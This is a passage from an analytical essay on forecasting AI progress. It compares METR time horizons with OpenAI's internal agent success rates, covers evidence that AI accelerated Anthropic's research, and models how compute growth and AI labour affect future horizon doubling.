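Some of the largest ratios rely on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation and not a METR measurement. On the original tasks, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, so 26.7 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of roughly 107 to 160 hours, or about three to four working weeks. Reports of METR's November update put the best recent models at about one working week. If that week is a 50% horizon, their 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours, and the ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon falls from 133 to between 33 and 50, which is still a large gap.

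Some requests may also be impossible. METR writes its tasks so that a capable person can finish them, but a researcher may ask an agent to make a bad method work or to find a bug in code that has none. No improvement in the model would turn these failures into successes. Suppose one in five requests at OpenAI is of this kind. Dividing the agents' success rates by 0.8 gives their success rates on the possible requests, and applying METR's curve to these adjusted rates gives different results.

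| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, all requests | 0.85 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 50% horizon, possible requests only | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 80% horizon, all requests | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon, possible requests only | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

On this assumption, the 80% horizon doubles about every six months instead of staying almost flat, and the 50% horizon doubles about every four months. One in five is a guess, and a person would fail at those requests too, but the calculation shows that a fairly ordinary number of bad requests could produce most of the apparent stagnation. Naam discusses impossible tasks and the possibility that the ECI is not the ideal measure in an addendum on objections.

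Researchers may also delegate harder work as agents improve. Suppose in spring 90% of requests of a given length are tidy and 10% are messy, and agents succeed at 60% of the tidy ones and 10% of the messy ones. Their overall success rate is 55%. By autumn they succeed at 80% of the tidy requests and 20% of the messy ones, but half of the requests are now messy. The overall rate falls to 50%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds.

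OpenAI's September report found that researchers increasingly delegated higher-level and longer tasks. Among Codex users more broadly, The Next Web reports that the number of active users rose fivefold in the first half of 2026 and requests for tasks of eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold, so long requests per user roughly doubled. The Next Web cautions that all these statistics come from OpenAI, which profits from the product.

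OpenAI compares tasks of similar length, so longer requests don't automatically lower the success rate within a length band. The objection that agents improved faster than OpenAI's figures suggest requires that four-hour requests in October were harder than four-hour requests in March, but they could also have been easier. In June, the median use of agents in OpenAI's research department was 56 times what it had been the previous November, and people with that much practice probably learn which jobs to keep for themselves. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise in success. A changing mix of tasks could therefore make OpenAI's figures either overstate or understate how fast agents improved.

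Differences between companies matter less. Critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, whose data would then understate what the best agents can do. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures. But the comparison of matching models measures each company's models against their own benchmark scores, and the ratios are similar for OpenAI and Google. The objection would hold only if Anthropic's benchmark scores carried over to real work differently from theirs, and we can't tell from its 26% figure whether they do.

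Another possible explanation is that the two kinds of data measure task length using people with different experience. METR times people who are new to a project, and in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, a three-hour task at OpenAI might count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. That alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7, but the comparison covered only a handful of issues at one organisation, which is weak evidence for any correction.

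This explanation would mean that METR did not mismeasure its tasks, but forecasts would still be wrong to treat a one-month horizon as the ability to do a month of a laboratory's work. If experienced staff are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, agents would reach that ability two to four doublings after they reach a one-month horizon, or about 8 to 15 months later at the recent pace. The case that benchmark horizons overstate the level of real research ability is therefore strong, whichever explanation is right, but the case that they also overstate its growth depends on seven months of data from a changing set of tasks. OpenAI could test the claim about growth by keeping a fixed sample of old requests and running each new model on them.

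## Whether measured progress has slowed

Benchmark records go back years further than OpenAI's internal figures, and they show that progress had sped up by late 2026. If the extra compute that long tasks need already outweighed everything that speeds AI up, progress should have slowed by then.

### The benchmark record

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months in the original study and every 3.6 months by November 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which steady progress appears as a straight line, also shows faster progress. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, that was above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra.

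One model above a trend line doesn't establish a new trend, and a single index can hide large differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

The most careful test of whether progress sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It measured progress with the ECI, METR's horizons, a combined maths index and WeirdML V2 (a set of unusual machine learning problems). Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

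On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the exact rate is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change.

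Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. This may exaggerate the growth of horizons in 2024, when many leading models had horizons in that range. It can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models' horizons had passed an hour by then.

### What forecasters expected

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Early in 2025, he thought larger reinforcement learning runs might produce very fast progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by that summer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered from about 25% to 15% his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029.

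He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he thought the improvement might be a one-time gain from o3, and that reinforcement learning on an unchanged pretrained model would bring diminishing returns. He therefore expected horizons to double around every 170 days for the next two years and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

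At that rate, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 15 hours by late November 2026. GPT-5 had a longer horizon on METR's later tasks, 3.6 hours, which would have grown to about 24 hours. The best models had reached about 40 hours (a working week) by then, four to eight months sooner than they would have at his rate. The gap is modest given how uncertain the longest horizons are, but the doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days) is also well below 170 days.

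One of his conditions also changed when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. Developers were no longer applying more reinforcement learning to pretrained models of the same size. His reasoning about diminishing returns may have been sound even though progress was faster than he forecast.

Other forecasts of slower progress have done no better so far. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of the year looked too low by March. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The early-2026 prediction that horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 still has a year left to come true.

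Some forecasts of AI progress look too fast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, but agents still can't do most research from start to finish. Missed forecasts of a slowdown are evidence against the forecasters' timing, and weaker evidence against the mechanism behind the forecasts.

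### Four explanations for the acceleration

More compute is the simplest explanation for faster progress, though it works only if compute growth has itself sped up or developers have moved compute to a more productive use. Developers have increased training compute enormously, but growth at a constant rate explains only constant progress.

AI developers moved compute to reinforcement learning, which could grow faster than total compute while its share was small. The timing fits Epoch AI's results, which show progress speeding up when reasoning models arrived. But models also began using more compute to answer questions in the same few months, so Epoch AI can't separate the two effects.

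If this explanation is right, progress should slow once the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total compute, but the earlier gains would remain. If horizons double every 3.6 months for two years instead of every seven months, they end up about nine times as long as they would otherwise have been, and that ratio persists even if growth then returns to the old rate.

Better-targeted training data could also raise scores. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and maths, where software can check the answers. WeirdML's steadier trend fits this explanation. Training on particular test questions is a less likely cause, because horizons kept growing at about the same rate when Kinniment and colleagues introduced much longer tasks. Training on the same kind of work could still have helped.

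The remaining explanation is that AI now speeds up AI research by letting researchers test more ideas in the same time. This can't explain the acceleration in 2024, when agents weren't good enough to help much. Progress can therefore speed up sharply without much help from AI, which makes it harder to attribute the next acceleration to AI.

The four explanations have different implications for future progress. Gains from a growing share of reinforcement learning in training eventually run out, and gains from targeted data depend on finding skills worth buying data for. Help from AI could keep increasing as models improve, unless scarce compute or poor research judgement limits it.

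### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to evidence on the last explanation. It examined AI research at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews with staff there and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

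*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline requests for evidence. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself, but it did learn when each model became available to most Anthropic employees.

Release dates can distort a trend. If a company cut the delay between internal use and public release from four months to one over a year, outsiders would see fifteen months of progress in twelve. Using internal dates avoids this problem, and including unreleased models adds data points between the public ones.

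METR's main statistical estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. METR also gave a broader judgement about progress on well-specified tasks, comparing October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Quantity | Multiple of the earlier pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
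| The same estimate under other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | |
| METR's judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in one index. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also reflects doubts about what the index measures. Neither range describes open-ended research. The lowest estimate from the alternative analyses is 1.1, which would mean progress barely sped up.

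METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed and the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be advancing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, so that help would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same 80% would mean that AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected.

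The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Some informal polls on the company's Slack produced estimates as high as 12 times, but METR gave them little weight because staff had answered without much thought. Writing code 12 times as fast also wouldn't speed up work on the next model by as much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

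METR was more confident in concluding that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic's training compute quadrupled every year, both before and after October 2025, then each doubling came with about 15 AECI points on METR's recent trend of about 29 points a year, up from about 8 before.

Progress per unit of training compute appears to have risen, at least on benchmarks. Progress per unit of total compute may have risen less, or fallen, because agents and experiments also use chips. METR can't settle this publicly, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

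Outsiders can't check the most important evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of it to protect information that could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR implies that the full case is stronger than the public one. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

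Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These estimates all rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

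The company also had reasons to favor different answers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for slower progress across the industry. METR's independence reduces this concern, but METR still depended on the company for access.

### A faster trend, a jump or catching up

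A proper test would compare similar teams at Anthropic working with and without AI for months. Nobody has such a comparison group, and few researchers would agree to give up AI for that long. METR therefore had to compare the company with its own past, when other things were different too.

Hiring is one of them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a collection of short LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) points out that METR's report quotes eleven researchers, two of whom brought up hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. A third favoured a factor unrelated to AI that Anthropic redacted. METR accepts that such factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the guess of 80% seems rather high for that period, even if not for October 2026.

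The acceleration might also be a one-time jump. Suppose a company's scores rise 15 points a year, and one year it also releases a larger model that adds 7 points. Scores rise 22 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual rate, then go back to rising 15 points a year. Until later results arrive, the jump looks like a faster trend.

The Mythos models are the obvious candidate for such a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that the results for the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible, and helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

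Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both changes and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 times as steep as before fitted the data well. Two of the internal models also share dates with public ones, so they may be versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the internal data contain fewer independent observations than points. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

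A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company set the industry's pace after its own acceleration, but each sped up only once, so the industry's pace didn't double twice. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

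A change in which company leads can look like a general acceleration, and AI revenue is an example. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the total grew faster without either company having to speed up.

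METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with catching up explaining only part of Anthropic's 1.9. The industry probably wouldn't have advanced much faster than before if Anthropic had only caught up, but the figure should be closer to 1.9 if AI were speeding up research equally everywhere. METR offers other explanations for the difference, including that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

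Later data should help separate these possibilities. If the cause is a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's trend line should be steeper than before but straight. If the main cause is AI's help, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless a bottleneck slows progress. OpenAI should then also speed up a second time, because its researchers use agents heavily too. Epoch AI's comparison of Fable 5.2 with the trend before GPT-6 Astra hints that Astra was above that trend too, but one or two models are too few to show a second acceleration.

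### What a rising benchmark trend can rule out

The recorded acceleration in benchmark progress is strong evidence against one version of the argument, in which the compute needed for long tasks had already become the main influence on that progress by 2026. For example, someone might have given this version a 50% chance of being true, and given progress a 20% chance of speeding up if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false. After seeing the acceleration, they should lower the 50% to 25%.

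Fast progress is still compatible with long research tasks yielding less per unit of compute, if other gains have so far outweighed that effect. But this version of the claim predicts less, so supporters who treat every fast year as consistent with it can't also count every slow year as proof.

Benchmarks also can't rule out slow progress on work they don't include. Under premise 4, the slowdown affects research where nobody has defined success in advance. AECI consists of well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far its results apply to broader work. Progress on AECI could double in pace while models improved at open-ended research no faster than before. If benchmark progress stopped because the tests had become too easy, research ability might still keep growing.

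This makes the argument hard to test, but only if its supporters rely on premise 4 whenever benchmark results are unfavourable. Each premise has testable consequences.

Premise 1 would be doubtful if models learned as much per unit of training compute from ten-hour tasks as from one-hour tasks. A developer could test this by training copies of the same model on tasks of different lengths with equal compute, then comparing them on new long tasks. If the copy trained on ten-hour tasks did at least as well as the copy trained on one-hour tasks, longer tasks would not be the handicap the premise describes. The experiment would be expensive, but a large company could run it with tasks it already has.

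If premise 2 is right, finished work near the limit of a model's ability should become more expensive relative to human pay as horizons grow. Successful attempts at METR's public tasks showed no such increase up to early 2026, which counts against the premise for tasks of up to about a day. A stronger test would repeat the calculation for tasks of a week or more and include the cost of failed attempts and checking.

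Premise 3 would look wrong if AI began to choose important research directions as soon as it could carry them out. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". If such independent contributions became routine within a few months, the expected delay between AI being able to solve problems and being able to find them would have been short. To test this, researchers would need to record who chose each project before they knew the outcome.

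Testing premise 4 requires a fixed set of open-ended questions that developers can't train on. Experts would judge the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Suppose models reach a one-week horizon on benchmarks and a two-week horizon 3.6 months later. If they can answer open-ended questions of each length 18 months after reaching that length on benchmarks, research ability is growing as fast as the benchmark horizon. If the delay grows from 18 months for one-week questions to nearly 22 months for two-week questions, research ability is taking twice as long to double as the benchmark horizon.

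The first result would refute the claim that benchmarks overstate the pace of progress, although they would still overstate the level. The second would support that claim, however fast benchmark scores were rising. Naam claims to see something like the second result in company data, but the mix of tasks in that data changes from month to month.

A forecast of a slowdown is the easiest part of the argument to test, provided it has a date. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months throughout 2027, they will be about three times as long at the end of the year as they would be if they returned to doubling every seven months. METR's confidence interval for a single model often spans a factor of three or more, so one new model wouldn't show which rate is correct, but a year of releases measured on the same tasks probably would.

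A slowdown wouldn't prove that long tasks were the cause, since a shortage of chips or a deliberate decision to slow down could have the same effect. If long tasks were the cause, progress should slow most on the longest tasks and on those where success is hardest to check. If progress slowed equally on short and long tasks, a general shortage of compute would be the better explanation.

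## How much slower growth in compute would delay longer tasks

Premise 5 is that growth in compute won't supply the extra compute that long research work needs. Testing it requires estimates of how fast compute will grow and how much more compute each doubling of the time horizon needs. The increase needed per doubling has fallen since 2025, so slower growth in compute would now delay long tasks by much less than forecasters calculated then.

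### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the two numbers in a short chain of equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. F is whatever function turns the product into a horizon.

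Algorithms improve through research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the equation Bloom and colleagues used for other technologies. If E stayed constant, A would grow more and more slowly. For A to grow at a steady rate, E has to keep growing, and A then grows at λ/β times the rate of E.

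If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Compute and horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, from which Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Everything in front of "growth of compute" is then a constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

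These growth rates are measured in doublings, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold growth, or one doubling a year instead of two. Suppose horizons double every four months while compute grows fourfold a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, horizons double every eight months. After two years they are 8 times as long as at the start, instead of 64 times.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45, which means doubling the horizon with unchanged algorithms takes about 4.6 times as much training compute. More compute also allows more experiments that improve the algorithms. If λ/β is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that they use in an appendix, doubling the horizon takes about 2.2 times as much compute overall.

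The estimate of γ comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models that differ in size but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after a correction for larger models that had trained on too little text for their size. The relationship held reasonably well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though it began to flatten at the top of that range. Two families are thin evidence, and many of the horizons were themselves estimated from other benchmarks.

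Fogelson and colleagues point out that a steady fall in errors per step would produce such a relationship. But by their figure, each halving of the error rate takes 90 times as much compute, far more than the 4.6 times that Whitfill and colleagues measured for each doubling of the horizon. The mechanism may explain the shape of the relationship, but it overstates the compute needed.

### The seven-year delay

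Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. Suppose growth falls to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was 16 months away at that point would take 64 months, a delay of four years, while one that was 28 months away would take 112 months, a delay of seven years. These numbers are illustrative, but the delays match the two in the forecast.

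The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute rises, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

The best models had a horizon of about a work week by November 2026, earlier than even the simple trend predicted. At one doubling every seven months, o3's 110-minute horizon would have reached 40 hours only in late 2027. The forecast slowdown in compute growth isn't due until about 2028, so that part of the forecast remains untested.

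The same reasoning gives much shorter delays from today's starting point. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in late November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months until compute growth halves at the start of 2028. A one-month horizon of 167 hours arrives in mid-2027, before the slowdown. A horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours, arrives in early 2029 instead of summer 2028, a delay of seven months. If compute growth instead fell to a quarter of its old rate, the delay would be 21 months. Both figures are for 50% reliability and assume that a given increase in compute keeps producing as much progress as it has recently.

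### When each doubling takes more compute

Each doubling of the horizon may take more compute as tasks get longer, for example because long training attempts provide so little feedback. This effect is separate from that of a chip shortage, which would slow progress on every kind of task.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, or doubles every six months. If each doubling of the horizon takes twice as much compute as the last, the horizon also doubles every six months. If each doubling takes four times as much, the horizon doubles only every twelve months, even with the same growth in compute.

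More generally, if compute grows by a factor g each year and each doubling of the horizon takes m times as much compute, the doubling time in months is

12 × log m / log g

| Compute needed for each doubling (m) | Fourfold growth a year | 2.5-fold growth a year | Twofold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 3.5 months | 5.3 months | 7 months |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
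| Four times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

Going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes 5.6 doublings. Those doublings would take about 20 months at the fastest pace in the table and more than 11 years at the slowest.

To date, m has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If it grew about fourfold a year throughout, each doubling took 2.2 times as much compute at the original doubling time of seven months, and 1.5 times as much at the recent 3.6 months. Compute would have had to grow tenfold a year for each recent doubling to take twice as much.

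This is the most direct evidence against premise 5, but m is an average over everything that changed. Developers moved compute to reinforcement learning, bought better-targeted data and got help from AI, and any of these could have hidden a rise in the compute needed for long tasks. The shift of compute to reinforcement learning can't continue indefinitely. If m returned to 2.2 and compute growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, horizons would double about every ten months, nearly three times the current doubling time.

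The fall in m also undermines the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes a fixed ratio between growth in horizons and growth in compute. That ratio has roughly doubled since the period they studied, and nobody knows whether the increase will last.

### How fast compute is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

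The leading developers are expanding faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

They can grow faster than the total supply because most AI compute probably still goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's estimates of the five richest developers' shares. But they can't do so for long. If a group of developers had a quarter of the world's AI compute and expanded fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have all of it in about three years. Competition for chips would slow the group well before then.

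Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start. This helps with finishing long tasks and generating attempts for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't necessarily help as much with pretraining runs and other large experiments.

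Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Suppose a developer's compute triples in a year, while the share that serves customers rises from 40% to 70%. Compute for research then grows only 1.5-fold. Research could therefore run short of compute even while the developer's total compute was still growing quickly.

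Lead time, the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, may also slow growth in compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead time. Renting chips for less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years.

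Longer lead times slow growth in compute because investors want to see the return on one expansion before they pay for the next. Compute grows tenfold a year if each tenfold expansion takes one year, but only about 2.2-fold a year if each takes three. Epoch AI estimated that a developer on OpenAI's path would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than in 2030, as the existing trend suggested. It acknowledged that the effect might be half as large and that companies can sometimes build much faster. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

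Growth in compute shows no sign of slowing yet. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. It also reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The forecast of slower growth had started from a rate of 2.2-fold a year. But the data centres that opened in 2026 mostly resulted from earlier decisions, and the expansions with the longest lead times are still to come. Money seems a less immediate obstacle. Looking at Anthropic's plans in August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop frontier compute from growing.

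### Whether AI labour can replace experimental compute

The weakest assumption in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues is that experimental compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips.

An appendix adds human researchers to the equations. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out, so including them changes little. AI agents could change the result much more, because companies can add them far faster than they can hire people.

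By the appendix's estimates, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep horizons growing at the same pace. That is fast, but the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and the agents also improved. Labour would have to keep growing about 6.7-fold every year, because a single jump would help only until the remaining improvements became harder to find.

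Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. But agents run on the same kinds of chips as experiments. AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company at that level can expand AI-driven work several times over, but eventually more agents mean fewer experiments.

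Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for the trade-off, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute held constant, 3.5 times as much labour doubles the speed of software progress. METR (2026) guessed the same figures for Anthropic. A hundred times as much labour would make progress about 13 times as fast. Extra labour is therefore very useful even when compute is scarce, but progress speeds up by much less than labour increases.

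Four times as much labour is a demanding standard. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes it as every technical employee getting four hours of work done in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this. Even if they had, the formula would give a speed-up of only about 2.1.

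The formula also overstates how well labour can replace compute at the extremes. It implies that a developer that lost 99% of its research compute could make up the loss with 43 times as many researchers, which can't be right for work that requires large experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute each month for 1,000 small experiments or ten large ones, and its staff can prepare only 100 experiments. Agents that do ten times as much work as the staff would let it run all 1,000 small experiments. But if the question can be answered only with large experiments, the staff can already prepare all ten, so the agents can help only by choosing or designing them better.

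Better choices are still worth a lot, as the TasteVal results showed, but each of TasteVal's experiments ran on one chip.

It is unclear how much research needs large experiments. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a handful of changes that help more in larger training runs, so small experiments would underestimate their value. In the same analysis, Epoch AI says that most software progress may come from better data, and warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of that progress nearly tenfold.

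In his 2025 essay for Interconnects, Lambert doubts that AI labour could overcome the shortage even if data mattered most. He describes a small set of artificial instructions that unexpectedly improved a model's maths and reasoning, a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He also expects companies to spend most of their scarce compute on fairly predictable gains for the next model, and to be reluctant to give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips.

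A reply beneath the essay argues that AI systems good enough to replace the best researchers would also handle messy data work. It cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a fifth of a company's compute runs 200,000 such systems at 40 times human speed, the equivalent of 8 million workers. In the scenario, they speed up research about 25-fold. Greenblatt's formula would give a factor of roughly 125 to 140 for a company that previously had 1,000 researchers, so the scenario already assumes that compute is a serious constraint. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI systems will become that good at research soon, which is the question in premise 3.

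The recent acceleration at Anthropic is the best available example of AI labour at work, but its cause is disputed. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Tadepalli reasons that when AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use becomes more valuable, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more research compute. That extra compute would then account for part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this does not rule out growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli's estimate rests on a model and on Anthropic's incentives. If it is right, AI labour has sped up research partly because experimental compute grew alongside it, and a shortage of chips would also reduce the benefit of adding agents.
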